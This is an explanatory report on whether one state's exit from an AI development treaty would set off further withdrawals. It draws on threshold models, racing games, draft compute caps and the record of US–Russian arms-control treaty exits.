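# Whether one state's withdrawal from an AI treaty would set off others, and what simultaneous racing would do to its lead and to safety

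## What an AI treaty would limit and how a state could leave it

An AI development treaty is an agreement between states that limits how advanced an AI system any of them may build. No such treaty exists. Researchers have proposed several, most of them out of concern about superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The fullest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It includes a draft treaty and argues that, because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, states should prevent anyone from building one until somebody does.

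Scher and colleagues want a treaty rather than national laws alone because a state that stopped by itself would soon fall behind. If only the United States paused, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody held back the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

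The same reasoning makes a treaty fragile. One capable party (a member with the chips, staff and money to train the most advanced AI soon after the limits end) might withdraw and begin to race. The other capable parties would then be in much the same position that led them to sign, except that they would not be racing themselves. Nobody has ever signed an AI development treaty, so whether they would also withdraw can only be inferred from draft texts, the history of other treaties, the gaps between today's AI developers, and formal models and experiments.

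### What a training compute cap restricts

The draft's central limit is a cap on training compute, the amount of computation used to train one AI system. To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of data through it on specialised chips, which adjust billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Inspectors can look for these chips, but they canneasily measure how capable a system will be. Training the most advanced models, known as frontier training, takes thousands of chips, which are expensive and have few other uses.

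Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need no approval or monitoring. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, and neither was the most advanced model of 2025. They set the limit low because, they concede, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

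A further rule would forbid anyone to gather more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. The limit is so low because, by this rough estimate, even 16 chips would reach the level at which monitoring starts in about two weeks, though they would need about four years to reach the level at which the ban starts.

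Under a cap of this kind, existing models stay legal to use, and data centres can keep running them for customers. Large stocks of AI chips would therefore stay in place, under inspection. A state that left the treaty could switch those chips from permitted to forbidden work without first building data centres.

A compute cap also doesn't stop research into better training methods. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap would not pause AI development even if it were set below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by restricting research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. If a treaty only capped compute, a state's researchers could spend the treaty years finding better methods on small models,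 and the state could try them all at full scale as soon as the limits ended. A state leaving a treaty that also banned such research would restart with older methods and with researchers who had been working on something else.

### Where diplomacy stood at the end of November 2026

Nothing that the United States and China have agreed so far resembles a cap. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A summit in Washington followed within days. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and they nearly match: a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. (The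 White House version has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has AI, because President Trump dislikes the word "artificial".)

Trump ruled out anything more at the time, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said he would "rather not integrate" with China because the United States was so far ahead, and he put its lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

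The November round took place in Shenzhen, around a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the assembled leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, hours before he met President Xi Jinping on 19 November, as Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A day later, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. That is a change from September, at least in words. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

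The other result is a pledge about war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the pledge. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a detailed version would govern how armies use AI, not how advanced a system either country may build. The two leaders were also due to work out the details of the incident channel in Shenzhen, but KJZZ and The Straits Times reported no agreement on it in their accounts of the trip's results.

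Competition continued throughout. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Other countries are also dividing into groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, and 37 members of the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with a few states such as Kazakhstan in both.

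Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suspects that September's modest results were close to the most that US-China relations would allow. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his reason, which is that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the problem would persist after the two signed an agreement, because so small a gap would give each of them a reason to consider leaving.

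### How a state leaves a treaty

No AI treaty exists, so the likely terms of exit have to be inferred from older agreements. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly contain a procedure for a member that wants to withdraw before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

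Arms control treaties usually have a withdrawal clause like the one in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are, after which it is no longer legally bound. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, had a similar clause.

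The words "if it decides" let the state that wants to leave judge for itself whether the events are extraordinary enough. Finke's example of such an event for AI is a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtaining enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit. Another capable party's departure would surely be at least as good a reason. So once one state had used the clause in order to race, every remaining rival would have a better ground for using it than the first state had.

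Other governments can dispute a withdrawal, though that may not achieve much. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. He expects an AI treaty to have the same weakness unless its members can physically shut down each other's data centres. Without that power, the main consequence for a state that broke the treaty would be damage to its reputation.

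If the treaty had no exit clause, the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. A member could then leave only if all the others consented, the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. The Convention also lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee, that removes an essential basis of their consent, and that radically transforms their remaining obligations. A rival's sprint (an all-out national effort to reach more advanced AI quickly) might meet the last two conditions, but it would be hard to call unforeseen, since fear of such a sprint would have been a large part of why the states signed.

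A state that withdraws from the treaty announces it and remains bound until its notice period ends, so its rivals get some warning. A state that cheats stays in the treaty and secretly trains a forbidden model while still benefiting from the others' restraint, and they find out late or never.

Suspension falls between the two. The state openly stops carrying out some or all of its obligations but remains a member, and it can resume them later without negotiating its way back in. Russia did this in 2023 with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. For an AI treaty the distinction could matter little, because a state that suspended the cap could train whatever it liked, possibly without notice, and its rivals would care much more about the training than about the legal term for it.

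### What the remaining states could do

If one state leaves a two-state treaty, the treaty ends and the other state is no longer bound. The remaining members of a larger treaty are still bound to one another after a departure, and each one capable of racing has to decide whether to stay or leave.

Another member could stay in the treaty, keep to the cap, and press the departing state to come back. It would have to accept falling behind for as long as that state trained larger models. It could still prepare, because if the treaty set only a cap, it could buy chips and improve its methods without breaking any rule.

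A state could give notice and become legally free of the treaty, but still train nothing, or not much, above the old limit. A government might do this to keep its options open, or to threaten a race in the hope of avoiding one. But inspections would probably end along with the treaty obligations, and the state's rivals would then have to rely on its word and their own spies to know whether it was holding back.

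Or it could leave and begin a counter-sprint, a sprint of its own in answer to the first.

A state can leave an AI treaty over intrusive inspections or a domestic election, with no plan to train anything. Other states may remain in the treaty while racing in secret. The number of withdrawals is therefore a poor guide to how many states are racing.

The effects of a first withdrawal would depend on whether it started an exit cascade, in which each departure helps to cause the next, on how many of the states that left would then sprint, and on how soon those states could start. The first state's head start is the time between its restart and a follower's, while its lead is how many months of progress separate its AI from the follower's. A state that was behind when the treaty began could restart first and still be behind a year later.

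A developer well ahead of its rivals has a safety margin, meaning time it can spend making a system safe without a rival overtaking it, although it may choose not to use that time. In a multipolar race, where three or more states compete and none is clearly ahead, the margin could shrink to almost nothing for all of them. Whether one state's withdrawal would lead to such a race depends on whether other states would follow it out of the treaty, and that depends on what they would expect to lose by staying.

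## Why one withdrawal might lead others to withdraw

The members of an AI treaty would differ in how many departures they would tolerate before leaving themselves. One government might leave as soon as its main rival did, while another might stay until the treaty had plainly collapsed. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled groups whose members differ in this way. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no decision whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have already made it, and leaving a treaty fits that description.

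### Thresholds and exit cascades

An actor's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before it will, which is the point where joining them starts to do it more good than harm. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square whose thresholds for rioting run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

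Suppose five capable states, A to E, have signed an AI treaty, and A will leave regardless of what the others do. How many of the other four follow depends on small differences among them.

| Thresholds of A, B, C, D and E | How B counts A's exit | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | As one departure | All five |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | As one departure | Only A |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | As two departures | All five |
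| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | As half a departure | Only A |

The top two rows are a small version of Granovetter's example. If B will leave once one other state has left, A's exit leads B to leave, followed by C, D and E in turn. If B waits for two others, only A leaves. The average threshold is 2 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, so a survey of members' average commitment would show little difference between the two treaties.

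Granovetter writes the process as r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when r = F(r). In the first treaty, the share that has left rises from 20% to 40% and on to 100%. In the second, only 20% of the members have a threshold of 20% or lower, so withdrawals stop at 20%.

Thresholds that aren't evenly spaced can behave this way too. Granovetter also modeled crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. Only about six people rioted when the thresholds were bunched fairly closely around that average, but nearly everybody did once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

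So far every departure has counted the same, which is unrealistic for states. In one version of Granovetter's model, people give their friends' behaviour double weight. A man who will riot once half the crowd does is in a crowd of 100 with 48 rioters, so he would normally stay out. But 20 of the 100 are his friends, and 15 of them are rioting. Counting each friend twice, he sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in.

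Among states, a main rival's exit would carry the extra weight. In the third row of the table, B still needs two departures but counts A's as two, because A is the state it fears most. B leaves, and the others follow as before, although none of them cares especially about A. A single rivalry can therefore restart a cascade that would otherwise have failed. Unequal weights can also stop a cascade. In the fourth row, B regards A as a minor member and gives its exit half weight, so B stays. Nobody else has a low enough threshold to go next. Granovetter's simulations showed a similar effect. When he added friendships to the evenly spaced crowd, the riot that had drawn in all 100 people most often ended with a single rioter.

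Which state left an AI treaty would therefore matter more than how many did. The departure of a member with few chips might not affect whether the United States or China stayed, but if either of those two left, it would strongly influence the other's decision.

Governments also leave treaties for reasons unrelated to the other members, such as an election. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individuals' behavior makes a cascade less sensitive to small differences in thresholds. In the second treaty in the table, for example, the gap after A protects the treaty only as long as no other state leaves by chance. If a new government in C withdrew over inspections, two states would have left, so B would follow, and then D and E.

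Nobody knows any government's threshold for leaving an AI treaty, and the governments may not know themselves. The simple model also doesn't allow a state to rejoin after leaving. In practice, each state would have two thresholds, one for leaving and a higher one for racing, because giving notice is a precaution that takes little effort compared with racing. A middling power might even become less willing to race as others joined in, if it concluded that it could never catch two much stronger states that were already racing.

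### What the follower gains by racing

Granovetter takes thresholds as given. Explaining why a state might follow its rival means comparing what it would get by racing with what it would get by holding back. The usual tool is a two-player game, though Granovetter warns that such games assume all the actors are alike and choose at the same time. The timing assumption matters less here, because a follower already knows that the other state has left and only has to find its best reply.

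Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use two such games in *Against racing to AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They think supporters of racing see the world as a prisoner's dilemma, while they themselves see it as an assurance game (also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma). The numbers are payoffs to one state, and its rival faces the same ones.

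| Game | This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game | Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Race | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. In the assurance game, a state does better by holding back as long as its rival does, because it gets 5 rather than the 3 it would get by racing. If the rival races, it does better to race too.

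In both games, then, a state does best to race once its rival is certainly racing. The games differ on what happens before and after that point. In a prisoner's dilemma, both members wanted to leave from the day they signed, and only penalties or the fear of retaliation kept them in. In an assurance game, neither wanted to leave, and the first exit probably came from mistrust or a change of government. The two states would also find it easier to return to the treaty than in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would want to keep to it once it believed the other would.

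The games also give different results when a rival has withdrawn but may not be racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower races anyway. In the assurance game, its choice depends on p, the probability it gives to the rival racing. Holding back is worth 5(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so holding back is better as long as p is below two-thirds. A follower could therefore do better by waiting even if it thought the other state had more likely than not begun to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their numbers means much. Other numbers in the same order would raise or lower the two-thirds threshold, but waiting would always be better at some level of doubt.

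They reach the assurance game from the prisoner's dilemma in three steps:

- They cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because hurried development raises the risk of catastrophe.
- They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not let a state dominate the others.
- They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation can reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps of war.

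The first step takes up much of their paper, but on its own it doesn't change either state's best reply. A state whose rival is racing still gets 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. Its best reply would change only if a race between two states were worse than losing to a rival that raced alone, say −1 against 0. The follower would then do better to hold back even if its rival races, and there would be no cascade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction might well be worse than a rival's victory, but they set the point aside.

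### From a rival's exit to a sprint

The usual argument for why being the only state not racing would be so bad depends on three uncertain claims: that a rival that leaves the treaty will race, that racing will get it to AGI first, and that AGI will give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state.

A state can leave a treaty without racing, and even if it does race, being slightly ahead might not let it dominate other states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a staircase of capability levels, and suggest that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. On that view, a follower only needs to avoid falling very far behind, which may take much less than racing at full speed. It might do this by stealing the leader's models, for instance, though that would bring its own dangers.

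The leader would also have to stay in control of the AI it built. If it lost control, it would have no advantage over anyone. The follower would still suffer the consequences, but winning the race might not have spared it either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several dangers that remain even when an AI does what its developers want, including misuse by whoever controls it and a preventive war started by a state that fears domination. If the follower won the race, other states would fear domination by it.

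Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly reply that the argument for racing treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. They argue that one state's racing makes its rival more likely to race, for two reasons. First, it gives the rival reason to think it must race too to avoid domination, and may wrongly convince the rival that mutual restraint was never possible. Second, a state that holds back can try to stop its rival in other ways, such as offering cooperation or threatening sabotage, and some of these work badly for a state that is itself racing. If they are right, a government that starts racing because it expects others to race can cause them to do so.

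This argument is about how governments would reason, and it is not based on data about how any government responded to a rival's AI sprint. In July 2025, one could still argue that the world was not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers were moving freely between countries.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument applies most strongly to the state considering leaving first, because its exit may create the rivals it wants to outrun. The argument offers less guidance to a state deciding whether to follow, because they take no position on whether a state should race when it is certain that its opponent will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, but a government whose rival had just left a treaty and switched its data centres to forbidden training might feel fairly certain. The argument would still apply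 if the first state could be persuaded to stop, or if third states were watching, since racing in response would push them towards racing too.

Even strong supporters of a treaty think some members might abandon it if another state broke away. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that proposed the draft treaty, considers a state that races to build superintelligence, hoping to finish before anyone can stop it. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project, but those with their own chips might stop complying and join the race if they were unsure that sabotage would work. The team doesn't estimate how likely this is. In this scenario, a state that follows the first must have the hardware to race and must doubt that anyone can halt the first state.

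### A model in which restraint can pay

Two recent papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about how the fear of catastrophe would affect a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that if governments fear losing control of superintelligence enough, a moratorium serves their own interests. (The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.)

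In the model, each of two states chooses to pause or to race. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing state wins, it keeps control. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a state that wins safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1; at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Loss of control harms both states by C, whichever state causes it. If C is 5, a government considers losing control five times as bad as a safe win is good.

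The parameter σ represents uncertainty about the technology. The more capable or faster state almost always wins when σ is small, but the outcome gets closer to a lottery as σ grows. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ, or by about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these chances.

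| What the two states do | This state wins safely | Someone loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| Only this state races | 69% | 12% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |
| Only the rival races | 18% | 12% |

A state that leaves first and races alone raises its chance of a safe win by about 19 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by about 12, so it does better to stay if C is above roughly 1.6. If its rival is already racing, a state that joins in raises its chance of a safe win by about 24 points and the risk by less than 3, so it does better to hold back only if C is above roughly 8.9.

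These figures give the thresholds for a treaty between two equal states. A government that put C below 1.6 would leave on its own, so its threshold is 0. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it would stay if its rival stayed and race if its rival raced, so its threshold is 1. Above 8.9, it would hold back whatever its rival did. One state's exit changes the other's behaviour only in the middle range, where the game is an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues call this range Trust.

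The width of the range depends heavily on the other assumptions. If σ doubles to 0.2, the level of C at which a follower would hold back falls from 8.9 to about 2.2. If instead W is 0.7, so that losing is less disastrous, it falls to about 5.9. Relative strength also matters, because a state that was behind would be more willing to follow than one that was ahead. Suppose one state has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the weaker state started racing, the stronger would hold back once C passed about 4.3. If the stronger started, the weaker would hold back only once C passed about 13.4.

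Roussel and colleagues argue that the value of C governments have in mind is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are evidence that concern has spread, but they don't show that any government thinks losing control would be nine times, or even twice, as bad as winning would be good. Signatories also gave up little by signing the declarations. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be only limited room for a moratorium, and they expect that adding more states would shrink the range of conditions in which pausing is rational.

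### A model in which the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no catastrophe, however large, would deter a state from racing once its rival is racing. His model has a leader, the first state to deploy AGI, and a follower, which doesn't deploy. The AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability π it is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The payoffs are:

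Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. The state prefers to lead whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not include D.

Suppose, for example, that the AGI is worth 60, costs 10, has an even chance of being safe, and gives the follower nothing. If a catastrophe costs 100, the leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50. If it costs 1,000, the payoffs are −480 and −500. Leading is better by 20 in both cases, although both states would prefer that nobody deploy it.

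Tan calls this the suicide region: the range of values of V for which a state would rather lead than follow, even though leading has a negative expected payoff. In the example it runs from 20 to 120 when a catastrophe costs 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when it costs 1,000. A larger catastrophe makes the region wider. (Tan's proof of this subtracts the two ends in the wrong order, but the result holds once they are put right.)

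A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to race. Tan shows that its gain from leading rises by D(π_self − π_rival), where D is the loss from a catastrophe and π_self and π_rival are the probabilities it assigns to its own AGI and its rival's being safe. If it thinks its own AGI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe and D is 1,000, the gain rises by 100. The more such a state fears a catastrophe, the stronger this reason to race becomes. Both governments could believe their own AGI is the safer one, but at least one of them would be wrong.

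### Why the two models disagree

The disagreement is partly about what a state can achieve by holding back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins the result is safe. Pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe only through this chance of a safe win. An 18% chance seems too high for a state still under a compute cap, which could hardly build superintelligence before a rival that had escaped the cap. If the chance is zero instead, the risk of catastrophe is 15% whether or not the follower races. The risk then cancels out of the follower's decision, as in Tan's model, and the follower races whatever the value of C.

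Tan assumes that somebody will deploy and treats the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to cooperate before a race begins, and cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. But if both states in Tan's own example could wait, waiting together would be worth 0, leading −30 and following −50. Each state would then want to wait as long as it expected the other to, as in the assurance game. The suicide region is also the range in which two states that trusted each other would both prefer to keep a treaty, and that range widens as the danger grows.

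Read this way, the models are fairly compatible. Fear of catastrophe can keep states in a treaty while every capable party believes the others will stay. It does much less to restrain a state whose rival is certainly racing and can't be stopped. A first withdrawal matters because it may move the remaining states from the first situation to the second.

One withdrawal need not lead others to withdraw at once. Tan's comparison concerns the moment when a state could deploy AGI, and a state that had just left a compute cap might be years from that point. He accepts that reliable monitoring could remove the pressure to hurry if it showed that a rival could not deploy AGI for a long time. But a withdrawal would probably end the inspections that could show this.

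Both models also leave out the possibility that a follower's decision to race would make the first state's AI more dangerous, which would matter to the follower. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control whether it races against another state or alone. Tan makes safety depend on how long a developer spends on research, but compares leading and following at the same moment, so the danger is the same in both. If the follower's racing made the first state hurry, the losses from catastrophe would no longer cancel out in the comparison.

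Suppose, purely for illustration, that a follower has no chance of winning if it holds back, and a 50% chance if it races and control is not lost. Suppose also that its entry raises the risk of losing control from 15% to 25%. On Roussel and colleagues' scale, where winning is worth 1 and losing control is worth −C, holding back is worth −0.15C and racing is worth 0.375 − 0.25C. The follower therefore does better to hold back if C is above 3.75. If its entry left the risk at 15%, as Roussel and colleagues assume, it would do better to race at any value of C.

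A government deciding whether to follow would therefore need to judge how likely it was that its rival was racing, how far it could fall behind before it was in real danger, and whether joining the race would make the rival more reckless. In the first weeks after a withdrawal, it would know little about any of these, and its rivals might see even precautions, such as giving notice of withdrawal or buying chips, as signs that it had started racing.

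## How rivals responded when a state left an arms control treaty

The United States, its NATO allies and Russia have had to decide whether to follow a rival out of a weapons treaty, though no government has faced that decision with an AI treaty. Four times between 2002 and 2023, one side left a treaty that also bound the other. A fifth treaty, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

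| Treaty | How it ended | What the other side did | What happened to the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | US left on 13 June 2002 | Russia abandoned START II on 14 June 2002 | Both sides' deployed warheads fell for years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | US announced its exit on 1 February 2019 and left on 2 August | Russia suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019 and ended its own moratorium on 4 August 2025 | US test within 16 days, but no launcher abroad until 2024; Russia had allegedly built a banned missile years earlier |
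| Open Skies | US left on 22 November 2020 | Russia left on 18 December 2021; the other 32 members stayed | The treaty did not limit weapons |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | Russia left on 7 November 2023 | NATO members announced a suspension the same day | Europe was already rearming because of the war in Ukraine |
| New START | Expired on 5 February 2026 | Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the US did | No clear sign of a build-up by November 2026 |

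After each of the four exits, the other side dropped a commitment of its own, about a day later in three cases and 13 months later in the case of Open Skies. It is much harder to find a rapid build-up that an exit clearly caused.

### The ABM Treaty and START II

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, because a state with good defences might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. Russia called the treaty the cornerstone of strategic stability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002), Russia warned that American missile defences would start a new arms race and that the agreements limiting offensive weapons depended on the treaty.

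President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. On paper, it set off another exit within a day, when Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to cut each side's deployed strategic warheads (those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers) to 3,500 at most.

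But START II had never taken effect. Russia had ratified it in 2000 on the condition that the United States approve several other agreements, including one that clarified the ABM Treaty. Russia had also said that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for abandoning START II. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the announcement more symbolic than substantive. Three weeks earlier, Bush and President Vladimir Putin had signed a new treaty that required each side to reduce its arsenal to 2,200 warheads or fewer by the end of 2012, well below START II's limit of 3,500.

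The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2002) quoted one Russian official who saw no need for retaliation, while Vladimir Zhirinovsky, an ultranationalist politician, celebrated because Russia could now do whatever it wanted. Russia did very little in response. The Russian arms control digest STAR Site reported that a Russian shipyard began removing the fuel from a Typhoon-class missile submarine that same month in order to scrap it, and that the United States paid for the work. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, suggested that Russia's reaction was muted partly because it didn't expect the United States to have a national missile defence soon. The United States installed the first interceptors in silos in 2004 and had only 44 by 2017.

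Meanwhile both arsenals shrank. START I, the 1991 treaty then in force, allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads. When the two countries first exchanged figures under New START in February 2011, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia 1,537. The two treaties counted warheads differently, but that difference is far too small to explain the drop.

The American and Russian governments both wanted smaller arsenals for reasons of their own, and would probably have reduced them whether or not the ABM Treaty survived. A month before he gave notice, Bush had pledged to cut the American force to no more than 2,200 warheads, the Arms Control Association reported. Russia had many ageing missiles and little money to replace them. The reductions therefore shouldn't be credited to the American exit, and the case doesn't show that rivals usually take such exits calmly.

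Russia did gain from abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target. Boese pointed out that Russia could now keep some of its old multiple-warhead missiles for longer, which was cheaper than building many new single-warhead ones. But START I was still in force, and it slowed the deployment of new multiple-warhead missiles. To put several warheads on its newest missile, the Topol-M, Russia would have had to modify the missile and declare it a new type, which was hard to do under the treaty. In 2010, the year after START I expired, Russia began fielding the Yars, a multiple-warhead missile derived from the Topol-M.

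A slower response was to develop new weapons. In March 2018 Putin presented several, including the heavy Sarmat missile and the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, and said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule, and they think Burevestnik is probably several years from being ready for use. Russia would have needed a successor to its old heavy missile anyway, so Putin's explanation may be partly an excuse. Even so, a count of warheads in the years after 2002 would miss this kind of work, because a state can design better weapons while it has fewer of them.

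### The INF Treaty and Russia's moratorium

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of developing and testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes the accusation as one of the reasons the Trump administration left the treaty in 2019.

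The United States announced on 1 February 2019 that it would suspend its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and leave in six months. Putin suspended Russia's obligations the next day. The treaty ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres, a range the treaty had banned for such missiles.

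The American military could test a missile within sixteen days because it had prepared. It had begun research on such missiles in 2017, which the treaty allowed, and the missile it tested was a version of the Tomahawk, which the navy had used for decades. Putting a weapon into the field took much longer. The army first sent a launcher for missiles of this range abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines, almost five years after the treaty ended. This suggests that when a treaty permits research, a state that leaves it may be able to demonstrate a weapon quickly but not build up its arsenal quickly.

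Russia declared a moratorium, saying it would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

Russia suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty within a day of the United States announcing its withdrawal, and the treaty had ended by August 2019. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a draft AI treaty, uses the INF Treaty as an example of how an agreement of unlimited duration can end. It dates the American withdrawal to 2019 and Russia's announcement to 2025, which makes Russia seem to have waited six years to respond.

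The moratorium may not have restrained Russia much either. In November 2024, more than eight months before it ended, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and it later deployed the missile to Belarus. According to Kristensen and colleagues, photographs of debris from early 2026 confirm that Russia has used the 9M729 in Ukraine, which supports reports of earlier use in 2022 and 2025. If the American accusation was right, the build-up began before any state left the treaty, and the first state to leave was responding to a rival that already had the weapon.

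### Open Skies and the CFE Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. The United States gave notice in May 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and left that November.

Russia considered staying for a while. It asked the remaining members to promise that they would not pass their photographs to the United States and would keep allowing Russian flights over American bases in Europe. In January 2021 it announced that it would leave because it had not received these assurances. It did not give formal notice until June, after the new Biden administration had said the United States would not rejoin.

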